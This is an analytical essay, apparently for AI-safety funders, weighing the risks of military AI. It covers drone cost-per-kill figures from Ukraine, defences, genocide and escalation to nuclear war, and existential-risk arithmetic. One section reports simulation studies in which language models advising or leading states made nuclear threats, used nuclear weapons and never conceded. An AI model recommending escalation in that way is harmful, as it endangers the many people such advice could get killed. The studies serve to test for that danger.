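Founders Pledge writes that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, and presents this as nearly confirming Aguirre's estimate. The figure probably comes from Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military. In March 2026, Brovdi told The Economist that each kill cost $878 in matériel (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). In June, the branch's data put the average over the past year at $918, which Reuters said it could not verify (*Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*, 2026).

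The $878 covers only matériel (equipment and ammunition), not pay, training or intelligence. The data may also count some wounded soldiers as dead. Reuters reports that the branch killed more than 50,900 soldiers in the first five months of 2026, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) gives 102,000 as the total killed and wounded over twelve months. If both are right, deaths in those five months make up about half of the year's killed and wounded, which seems unlikely.

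Other Ukrainian figures are higher. The ministry's *Mission Control data* puts the cost of one casualty at $3,032 in June. If one casualty in three died, that would be about $9,100 per death. A brigade's chief of staff said it costs up to $5,000 on average to kill an infantryman and that the aim should be $100, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024) reported another commander's figures, which implied about $20,000 per kill. Costs have probably fallen, but units count them too differently to tell by how much.

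The drones themselves also cost more than Aguirre assumes. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, gives a price four times as high.

| Basis | Cost per death | Cost of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's 2020 assumptions | $400 | $400 million |
| Brovdi's yearly average (Reuters) | $918 | $918 million |
| Founders Pledge | About $1,000 | About $1 billion |
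| Aguirre's method with a $400 drone | $1,600 | $1.6 billion |
| Official cost per casualty, if all died (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) | $3,032 | $3 billion |
| Brigade's chief of staff (dev.ua) | Up to $5,000 | Up to $5 billion |
| Aguirre's method with a $400 drone and one success in ten | $8,000 | $8 billion |
| Official cost per casualty, if one in three died | About $9,100 | $9.1 billion |

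The totals vary widely, but many national defence budgets could cover even the highest, so the price would not stop a state that wanted to kill a million people with drones. But the table only multiplies an average and leaves out the people, time and targets that such a campaign would need.

### How many people each death takes

Aguirre's definition depends on one person being able to kill many. Ukraine's drone forces are far from that. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) describes how they have grown since 2023 into an organisation of companies, regiments and a separate branch of the armed forces.

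Brovdi's branch makes up 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's armed forces, or about 22,500 people if those forces number about 900,000. It killed or wounded 102,000 Russians in a year, which works out to one casualty a day for about every 80 members. At that rate, causing 100,000 casualties in a single day would take about 8 million people. Killing 100,000 would take more, and counting the factory workers and intelligence officers outside the branch would raise the number further.

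The comparison is a little unfair to Aguirre, because drone crews at the front spend much of their time looking for hidden soldiers, and many do other jobs such as carrying supplies. The same crews could kill far more people in an undefended place. But autonomy would still have to cut the number of people needed to run the drones by a factor of thousands before a small group could direct an attack on the scale he described.

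Software has not yet had an effect of that size. Ukraine's battlefield system, DELTA, carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and its AI platform automatically picks out enemy objects in them. This saves people from searching the footage, but identifying objects is not the same as choosing whom to attack. Some drones can steer themselves to a target after a pilot has picked it, and the early reports mentioned above describe face-locking drones. Ukraine's published totals do not separate strikes in which a human chose the target from those in which software did.

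The number of missions per casualty is an indirect measure of how efficiently drones kill. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year End* quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that drone units were flying over 11,000 missions a day. If that was the average for March, they flew about ten missions for each of the month's 33,989 drone casualties. Kramarenko's *Syrsky summarised the results of the strikes against the enemy in June* reports over 437,000 missions that month, or about 16 per casualty. The increase doesn't mean that drones became less accurate, because missions include reconnaissance and attacks on equipment, but it does suggest that autonomy has not made killing dramatically more efficient.

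Recruitment is better evidence that one person cannot yet direct thousands of drones. Brovdi wants to double the branch's share of the armed forces to 5 per cent, and Syrskyi says that Russia plans to have 165,500 drone troops by the end of 2026. Neither army would need to recruit on this scale if one person could control that many drones.

This could change faster than the factories did. Brovdi's branch stores 10 to 12 terabytes of combat data a day for future AI models, and he wants to use data to remove "the human factor" from war. In a test, the United States launched 103 small drones that made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation, and Israel used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 to find, identify and strike targets, according to Maas and colleagues. Aguirre's attack would need nearly 2,000 times as many drones as the American test, but copying software costs very little once it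 works.

AI safety funders who worry about swarms should therefore pay more attention to how many people an attack requires per casualty than to the price of a drone, which is already low enough. A sharp fall in the number of people required would be a much clearer warning than cheaper drones, and it depends on the kind of AI progress these funders already follow.

### Defences

Aguirre assumes that half the drones would succeed, which makes little allowance for a prepared defender. Russia's long-range Shahed drones, which cost about $35,000 each, hit their targets less than 10 per cent of the time, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. Shaheds are larger than the drones Aguirre described and attack different targets, so the rate may not apply to his scenario, but it shows how far a practised defence can reduce an attacker's success.

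Ukraine neutralised more than 50,000 tactical drones and over 4,600 larger drones and missiles in August 2026, according to the ministry's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026). If a defence stops 90 per cent of the drones that would otherwise succeed, Aguirre's cost per death rises from $400 to $4,000, and the attacker needs 20 million drones to kill a million people, which is more than two years of Ukraine's reported output.

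Defence can cost more than attack, though. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, reports that it costs between $2,000 and $4 million to shoot down one of Russia's jet-powered drones, depending on the method, and that only cheap interceptor drones keep this affordable. Even at $2,000 each, stopping 200,000 drones would cost $400 million, ten times what Aguirre's attack would cost. A government would pay that to save 100,000 lives if it knew where and when the attack would come, but protecting every city all the time is much harder.

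Ukraine also built its defences over more than four years of war. Most cities have nothing similar, so the first large attack on one of them could be far more likely to succeed than attacks on Ukraine are now. Research on detection and civil defence would therefore be useful, and it would protect people whether a human or a computer controlled the drones.

### Terrorist groups

Maas and colleagues think terrorists probably could not kill a million people with drones and would struggle to prepare such an attack without anyone noticing. The evidence from Ukraine supports their view, since keeping many drones in use takes a large organisation.

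But a terrorist attack that killed 5,000 people, only 0.5 per cent of the one-million threshold, would be deadlier than the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. Aguirre also points out that the reaction to an attack can do more damage than the attack. The 2001 attacks cost trillions of dollars and led to more surveillance and war. A weapon that lets someone kill from a distance, with less risk and less chance of being caught, would also make assassinations easier.

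Maas and colleagues discuss two ways a small number of drones might do greater harm. If drones carried a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, the death toll would depend mainly on that weapon, so the better response is to control the dangerous material, which many funders of work on catastrophic risk already prioritize. Drones could also attack infrastructure that many people rely on, as armed groups in the Yemen conflict have done with oil pipelines and airports. They note that such attacks do not necessarily need autonomous weapons, so not all of this danger should be attributed to AI.

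Founders Pledge reported in 2026 that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 75 per cent chance that slaughterbots would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That threshold is far below the harms in Aguirre's estimate, and as Founders Pledge describes the question, many small attacks could add up to the total. Founders Pledge had earlier cited a Metaculus question on whether an autonomous assassination would take place by 2025, and none did. The 75 per cent forecast is a good reason to expect police and counter-terrorism agencies to face this problem, but it is weak evidence on whether swarms will become weapons of mass destruction.

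### Selective killing

Unlike a nuclear bomb, a drone swarm could kill selected people and leave buildings standing. Aguirre accepts that this could be a major advantage, because a more responsible army could attack only soldiers and program its drones never to target children or the wounded.

The same ability could make mass killing more tempting. Aguirre warns that an attacker could select people by ethnicity, language, clothing or individual identity, which might ease the moral doubts that discourage indiscriminate killing. Since a swarm would do little damage to property, it would also suit a government that wanted to seize territory. For these reasons, he thinks armed groups and states would be much more likely to use swarms than other weapons of mass destruction.

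The Rwandan genocide gives reason to doubt that a lack of technology is what limits such killing. In 1994, people armed mostly with machetes, clubs and guns murdered more than 500,000 others in about 100 days. Organisers who can find that many willing killers do not need drones. But killing this way depends on many people agreeing to take part, and the refusal of soldiers and neighbours is one of the few obstacles to it. An autonomous swarm would remove that obstacle, so the number of people needed to carry out each killing matters morally as well as militarily.

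"Selective" killing might also be much less selective than its planners expect. In the earlier classifier example, about five out of six people flagged did not belong to the target group. A government intent on genocide might not care, and many people outside the group it meant to kill would then be in danger too.

Maas and colleagues list genocide and mass repression among the cases that might change their conclusion, and say that researchers have barely explored them. But a genocide inside one country would fall outside their definition of a global catastrophe, which requires deaths across several regions. A funder who used that definition to decide what to fund would turn down work on one of the most plausible ways for autonomous weapons to kill a million people. Such work might include protecting the identity records a government would need to find its victims, which could save lives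 whether or not the killers used drones.

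## Escalation and precedent: how military AI could raise larger risks

A funder who cares only about existential risk might still pay for work on the risks of military AI, because military AI could make larger disasters more likely. The argument has three premises: that military AI makes war between major powers more likely or faster, that such a war could become nuclear or wreck the cooperation states may need to manage advanced AI, and that the funded work would reduce that danger.

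The "threat multiplier" account in Christian Ruhl's report for Founders Pledge describes several ways military AI could raise larger risks. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to check information, and officers may trust software more than they should. Complex systems also have more accidents, and an accident between rival armies can start a fight that neither wanted. Competition over military AI could make states less careful with far more powerful systems later. On this account, the wars that autonomous weapons help to start or widen matter more than the deaths they cause directly.

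### Wars that cost the attacker few soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues start from the favourable assumption that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human troops would. Wars could still become more common, because soldiers' deaths are a major political deterrent to starting one. A government that attacked a much weaker country with machines would face less opposition at home. The defenders, unable to kill many enemy soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect equally strong powers to have more small clashes, any of which could spread.

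Better engineering would not solve this problem, because more capable machines let an attacker risk fewer soldiers. The paper therefore recommends that states send autonomous weapons into combat only alongside human troops.

Aguirre's post for the Future of Life Institute describes another problem, which arises when autonomous weapons fight each other. An army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Each side therefore has a reason to make its machines harder to predict and quicker to react. Two such forces could turn a small clash into a battle before any officer had time to stop it.

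Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the danger may begin before anyone deploys AI weapons. Governments don't know how well their rivals' systems work, so they may overestimate those systems and spend more to keep up. They may even look for a conflict in which to test their own.

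A commenter on Aguirre's post doubted much of this, arguing that governments go to war mainly over national interests and that history does not show that more precise weapons make them much more willing to fight. An incident that destroys only machines may also give leaders less reason to retaliate. The commenter also questioned how these weapons could make dangerous escalation more likely and yet seem free of risk to the people who use them.

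Aguirre replied that autonomous weapons would cost less, put fewer of the attacker's people in danger and be harder to trace. He pointed to the American drone programme as a sign that lower risk makes violence easier, though the programme is better evidence about strikes on weak opponents than about war between nuclear powers, which have far more to lose. The tension is also smaller than it looks, since a leader can start a small fight that seems safe and misjudge the other side's response.

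### Six routes to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues see much more potential for a global catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons than in drone swarms. They describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Several involve nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, weapons and people a state relies on to order a nuclear strike or prevent an unauthorised one.

- Automated decisions: a state lets software authorise a launch or draw up the list of targets. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, which still had a small human crew. In a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.
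- Pressure on leaders: faster warfare leaves less time to decide. A leader may rush merely because the enemy seems to have faster systems, whether or not those systems work.
- Failures in supporting systems: AI causes a fault in a power grid, an intelligence network or the vehicles that carry warheads, and the fault spreads to nuclear forces.
- False information: AI-made disinformation misleads leaders in a crisis, or helps a third party provoke a war between two others.
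- Cyberattacks: AI helps an attacker break into nuclear command systems. An attack on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.
- Fear of a first strike: cheap naval drones track the submarines that a state relies on to retaliate. Its rival may then think that it can win by striking first, or the state itself may fear this and fire before it loses its weapons.

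The last of these is the only one in which a leader is likely to start a nuclear war on purpose, believing that striking first is the best choice. In most of the others, someone acts on wrong information, or people and machines fail together.

Automated launch is the most dramatic of the six routes, but probably not the most likely. Few states seem interested in it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises do little about the other five routes; for example, a president who alone can order a launch may still have six minutes to judge whether a warning is false.

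A nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but it might not be an existential one. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that dropping 100 nuclear bombs on cities and industrial areas could put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists still dispute the climate models behind such estimates. They also cite analyses in which humanity survives a war that kills more than 90 per cent of people, and the counterargument that a slower collapse might follow. A funder with a strictly existential remit therefore has to count only the part of nuclear risk that could end in extinction or permanent collapse.

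### Damage to cooperation on AI

Even without a war, military AI could make advanced AI harder to manage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that if governments come to see AI research as vital to defence, they will censor publications, restrict researchers' travel and limit international collaboration. The United States has already barred some Chinese researchers. The paper compares this with the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who became the father of China's rocket programme.

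The paper is mainly about science itself. An AI safety funder could add that American and Chinese researchers who can't work together will find it harder to share safety methods or help their governments agree on limits. That is plausible, but even harder to quantify than the risk of nuclear war.

### Aguirre's inequality

Supporters of autonomous weapons say using machines in place of soldiers could save soldiers' lives. Aguirre, in the Future of Life Institute post, weighs that benefit against a slightly higher risk of nuclear war. Let D be the number of soldiers who would die in a war between human armies, and N the number of people who would die if that war, or a related one, became nuclear. The chance of a nuclear war is p if humans fight and p′ if machines replace them.

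expected deaths with soldiers = D + pN

expected deaths with machines = p′N

Machines therefore save lives only if (p′ − p)N is less than D.

Aguirre puts D at tens of thousands at most and N at between one and seven billion. If D is 50,000 and N is one billion, the break-even point is 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.005 percentage points, so an increase in probability of 1 in 20,000 would cancel the gain.

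The war in Ukraine shows that D can be much larger. Ukraine reported roughly 40,000 Russian casualties a month in the summer of 2026. If a third of those were deaths, Russia was losing soldiers at a rate of about 160,000 a year, and three years at that rate would kill nearly 500,000.

| Soldiers saved (D) | Deaths in a nuclear war (N) | Rise in risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
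| 500,000 | 1 billion | 0.05 percentage points |
| 500,000 | 5 billion | 0.01 percentage points |

Even if replacing soldiers with machines saved 500,000 lives, an added 1-in-2,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would cancel out the expected benefit. This calculation favors using machines, because it assumes that they would save every soldier. Even in Ukraine, drones have not replaced the large numbers of soldiers at the front.

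Nobody knows p′ − p. Aguirre quotes estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. He then assumes, purely for illustration, that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 per cent, and calculates between 500,000 and 150 million additional expected deaths.

The sceptical commenter repeated the calculation with middling figures. If a war that would kill four billion people has a 10 per cent chance of happening, raising that chance by a tenth, to 11 per cent, adds 40 million expected deaths. Conflicts involving states kill about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut those deaths by a quarter, it would save around 650,000 lives over three decades. The commenter thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic, but came to agree that the effect on nuclear war mattered much more than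 some of the direct effects. With these figures, raising the chance of such a war from 10 per cent to about 10.016 per cent would offset the lives saved.

No available method can detect a change that small. There has never been an all-out nuclear war, so researchers have to combine records of near misses with expert judgement, and Maas and colleagues call the results extremely uncertain. Even the direction of the change is open to dispute. If leaders are less likely to retaliate when they lose only machines, p′ could be lower than p, and the huge value of N would then count in favour of the weapons.

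Aguirre has therefore shown that the effect on nuclear risk probably matters more than the soldiers' lives saved, but not what that effect is. Almost any new weapon that made war between major powers slightly more likely would also fail his test. The commenter suggested comparing work on autonomous weapons with work on hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyber weapons, which raise similar fears.

A funder's calculation is slightly different because it depends on how far a project would lower the risk. Suppose a $1 million project reduces the chance of a nuclear war with a billion deaths by one in a million. It would save 1,000 lives in expectation, at $1,000 each, but only one life if the true reduction were one in a billion. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by their results, so the funder has to judge whether the mechanism is believable and whether the right people would use the work.

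### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they start wars. These games test AI as a decision-maker or adviser, so they provide evidence about the danger of bad advice in a crisis but little about what happens when machines replace soldiers.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early version in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, copies of the same model played eight countries for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and began each game with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

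All five models escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. They tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. One of the five, GPT-4-Base, lacked the training that makes commercial chatbots less harmful, and the researchers did not consider it representative.

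*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The game sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

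| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war come from three cases. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse.

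After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models had eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but never used any of them.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, whose other features may explain part of the difference. Even so, testing a model only in calm conditions could miss this behaviour.

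Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, ran the largest test so far. They wrote 151 separate scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, rather than running a continuing game. Varying which country the model advised and how the prompt described the threat produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using force, either conventional or nuclear.

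Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. They chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy, so the researchers do not call it bias.

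The answers were also unstable. All five runs of an escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The language of a prompt can also affect the answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises the only nuclear power in a two-country game, and the other country cannot retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in that test when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

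### From games to real advisers

Payne's results look far more alarming than those of Jensen and colleagues, although both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games.

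The rest probably comes from the design. Payne's games always ended with a winner, and a model about to lose had no country to protect afterwards. A real leader who faces defeat still has reasons to avoid nuclear war. But a real crisis unfolds over many decisions, and single questions miss how one threat leads to another.

Neither study had human players for comparison, so neither can show that the models are more dangerous than the people they would advise. The best evidence on this is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but those models were much older than today's. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also says that its main aim is not to claim that models behave like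 human leaders or states.

The instability is the most useful finding for anyone deciding whether to buy such a system. Officers who ask a model once during a crisis can't tell whether a second try would have produced the opposite advice. The games can reveal such failures, but a good result would not prove that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

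An actual AI adviser would have access to military documents and instructions from its operators, and a human would decide what to do with its advice. The human might ignore a reckless suggestion, or accept it because of automation bias. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models interact. A funder could pay for an exercise in which former officials handle the same crisis with and without a model's advice. If the officials made more nuclear threats when they had the model's advice, that would be much stronger evidence of danger than the results of a game between two chatbots.

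### Autonomous weapons as practice for governing advanced AI

In the Future of Life Institute post, Aguirre also argues that rules for autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human can. This argument would hold even if autonomous weapons had no effect on the chance of war. With both technologies, rivals may race each other, governments keep secrets, and people may lose control of what they build. Bodies that already work on AI rules, such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tend to exclude military questions so that members can agree more easily. As a result, they get no practice at the disputes that would matter most in an AGI race.

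Aguirre considers these weapons an unusually good place to start, because the public dislikes them and few companies profited from them when he wrote in 2020. Commenters questioned whether success would carry over. One asked what anyone had learned about AGI from the treaty banning landmines, and suggested that states could agree more easily on civilian AI or supercomputers. Aguirre replied that the treaty banning biological weapons was a better comparison. He also argued that people would learn less from an agreement on an easier subject, since the point is to show that states can accept limits on something their armed forces care about.

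The commenter also objected that a ban is the wrong thing to practise if the aim is to develop AGI safely rather than prohibit it. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems while diplomats learned how to set and enforce limits.

Differences in technology are a more serious problem for him. Training the most advanced AI takes large clusters of expensive chips, which inspectors might be able to find and count. A drone needs very little computing power. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms, whose onboard computer had about a forty-eighth of the performance at which US export controls applied in 2023. Learning to monitor data centres would do little to help inspectors find autonomous drones, or vice versa.

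The actors may also differ. If private companies build AGI and armies play only a small part, experience negotiating with generals will be less useful. Aguirre accepts this but thinks it sensible to prepare for several possible futures. His case is probably stronger now, because governments take a much closer interest in the leading AI companies than they did in 2020.

Another commenter worried that few would trust a treaty, because states could develop autonomous weapons in secret more easily than chemical or nuclear weapons. Aguirre answered a similar concern by saying that secret or amateur programmes would still be much less dangerous than an open arms race between major powers. That is a reasonable defence of a weapons treaty, but it applies less well to AGI, where a single secret project might be enough to cause a disaster. His preferred comparison, the biological weapons treaty, has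 the same weakness, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

A failed negotiation would also set a precedent. The claim that autonomous weapons would be easy to restrict was more convincing before factories in Ukraine began making drones by the million and armies came to depend on them. The precedent argument is now a weak reason to spend heavily on a campaign for a ban, but it still gives funders some reason to support verification research or training diplomats in AI, since both could be useful even without a treaty.

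### What the argument would pay for

A funder who accepts the escalation argument should look for projects that make war between nuclear powers less likely. These might include talks between American and Chinese officers about how their drones behave, rules that keep naval drones away from nuclear submarines, protection of nuclear command systems from AI-assisted hacking, and tests of whether military chatbots recommend escalation. In the Founders Pledge report, Ruhl similarly advises donors to concentrate on the states most likely to build and use autonomous systems, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every country.

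But stability can also be harmful. A commenter on the Future of Life Institute post pointed out that autonomous weapons might let a dictator stay in power without popular support. If such a regime spread across the world and lasted, it could be an existential catastrophe. A funder who works only on relations between major powers could miss that danger, or even help protect such a regime.

The argument gives funders much less reason to protect civilians in wars that are unlikely to involve a nuclear exchange. It would not, by itself, justify paying to find schools on an old target list or to investigate errors in a system like Lavender. Some projects would both reduce the risk of escalation and protect civilians, such as research on automation bias, which affects officers who approve air strikes as well as those who watch for missiles. But the two aims can also conflict. If Simmons-Edler and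 colleagues are right, a weapon that spares both civilians and the attacker's own soldiers makes it somewhat easier politically to go to war. A funder concerned only with escalation might then decline to fund improvements to it, even if they would save thousands of lives in the next war.

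## Does the size of existential risk settle the matter?

A funder may care about civilians and still turn down a project that would save thousands of them. The usual defence is that the same money could lower the risk of human extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives. If this is right, it justifies leaving almost any smaller harm from military AI out of the portfolio. The argument makes a strong case that more is at stake in extinction, but a much weaker one about how much a particular grant can achieve.

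### The argument for leaving smaller harms out

The argument has four premises:

- Extinction is far worse than any smaller disaster, because it destroys the future as well as the present.
- A funder should maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
- The existential risk from AI is not tiny.
- A given amount of money or work reduces that risk by about the same proportion as it would reduce a smaller one.

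The claim about extinction owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom quotes his comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he expected most people to disagree. With today's population, the 99 per cent war would kill about 7.9 billion people. The other war would kill only 80 million more, but it would also end human history. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

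Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, an existential catastrophe could prevent 10^16 future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, or 100 million, lives in expectation. He suggests a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He doesn't treat the rule as absolute, since there are other moral ends.

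Estimates of the existential risk from AI are mostly informed guesses. Shulman and Thornley collect several from 2020 to 2022 in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 10 per cent over the next century, based on a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10 per cent by 2070. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley warn that small changes in wording had strongly affected the answers to an earlier survey.

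### Counting only people who are alive today

The argument may hold even without counting future generations. Suppose that, over the same period, military AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a war that kills one million people, and advanced AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive.

expected deaths from the war = 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

expected deaths from extinction = 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

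Extinction accounts for 160 times as many expected deaths. The two are equal only if the probability of extinction is 50,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is 0.000625 per cent, or 1 in 160,000. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate is a thousand times too high would still expect 800,000 deaths from extinction, 16 times as many as from the war. (Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that leave people alive but powerless, so not all of it belongs in a count of deaths.)

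However, a funder pays for a reduction in risk. If $10 million would cut either risk by 1 per cent of its current level, it would save 500 lives in expectation if spent on preventing the war and 80,000 if spent on preventing extinction. But if it would cut the risk of war by 20 per cent and the risk of extinction by only 0.1 per cent, the war project would save 10,000 lives and the extinction project 8,000. Nobody has measured either effect, so equal tractability is the premise with the least evidence behind it. The result would be overturned if the military project's percentage cut in risk were more than 160 times as large as the extinction project's.

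Such a gap is possible for some projects. Engineers can check whether a tool finds the schools on a target list, and an army could adopt it within months, while researchers working on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet may not learn for years whether their methods work. But a tool that fixes one army's target list affects only a small part of the risk from military AI, so it may also reduce the total very little.

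### How many future lives are at stake

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that a future with more good lives is better. He still thinks common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude.

One mistake is to assume that people today can achieve a small reduction in risk over a billion years. For Bostrom's reduction to deliver what he describes, humanity must have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long. That requires a risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many of the writers who use this argument put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. People alive now may be able to make this century safer, but they have little control over the millions of centuries that follow.

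Another mistake is to ignore the other ways humanity might end. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity will survive for about four more centuries on average. On Bostrom's assumption of a billion lives per century, that leaves four billion future lives instead of 10^16. Adding them to the eight billion people alive today would raise the ratio in the example from 160 to 240. Pessimism about existential risk can therefore weaken the case for reducing any one source of it, because people saved from one catastrophe may soon face another.

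The third mistake is to assume that people will fill the space available. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and Thorstad cites a projection that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. With those figures, the ratio in the example would be between 560 and 760.

Defenders of the astronomical figures can reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, surviving this century might secure an enormous future. An AI safety funder has some reason to believe this hypothesis, since advanced AI that stayed under human control might help people manage pandemics and nuclear weapons, though it might also help them invent new weapons. Thorstad is right that supporters of the astronomical case need to argue for the hypothesis directly, because so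 much of their case depends on it. He concedes that digital minds, if people ever create them, might multiply far faster than humans do.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors of a smaller disaster would eventually rebuild their numbers. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this in economic models of population. In a model where land and other resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and raise more children, so the population recovers. But if social norms determine family size, a population that loses 10 per cent of its people stays 10 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Recovery also fails in standard economic models when a disaster destroys people and capital in the same proportion, because wages and wealth per person don't change.

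If losses persist in this way, a war that kills one million of today's eight billion people also removes 0.0125 per cent of everyone who would have lived later. Counting future generations then multiplies both sides of the example by the same factor, so the ratio remains 160 to 1.

Alexandrie and Eden go further, arguing that preventing such a loss could be at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction. This depends on their assumption that governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar helps living people equally, whichever risk it goes to. Shulman and Thornley believe that the US government seriously underspends on catastrophes that would kill billions. If the government neglects those catastrophes more than smaller ones, work to prevent extinction could still be more cost-effective.

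The original 160-to-1 ratio counts no future people, so none of these objections removes it. But they make it much harder to claim that the stakes are so high that a funder needn't compare projects.

### Tiny probabilities

Maximising expected value can lead to strange conclusions when the possible gains are large enough. Bostrom suggests that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point could be worth more than saving a billion lives. By that reasoning, almost any project with a remote connection to extinction would outrank feeding people in a famine. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism".

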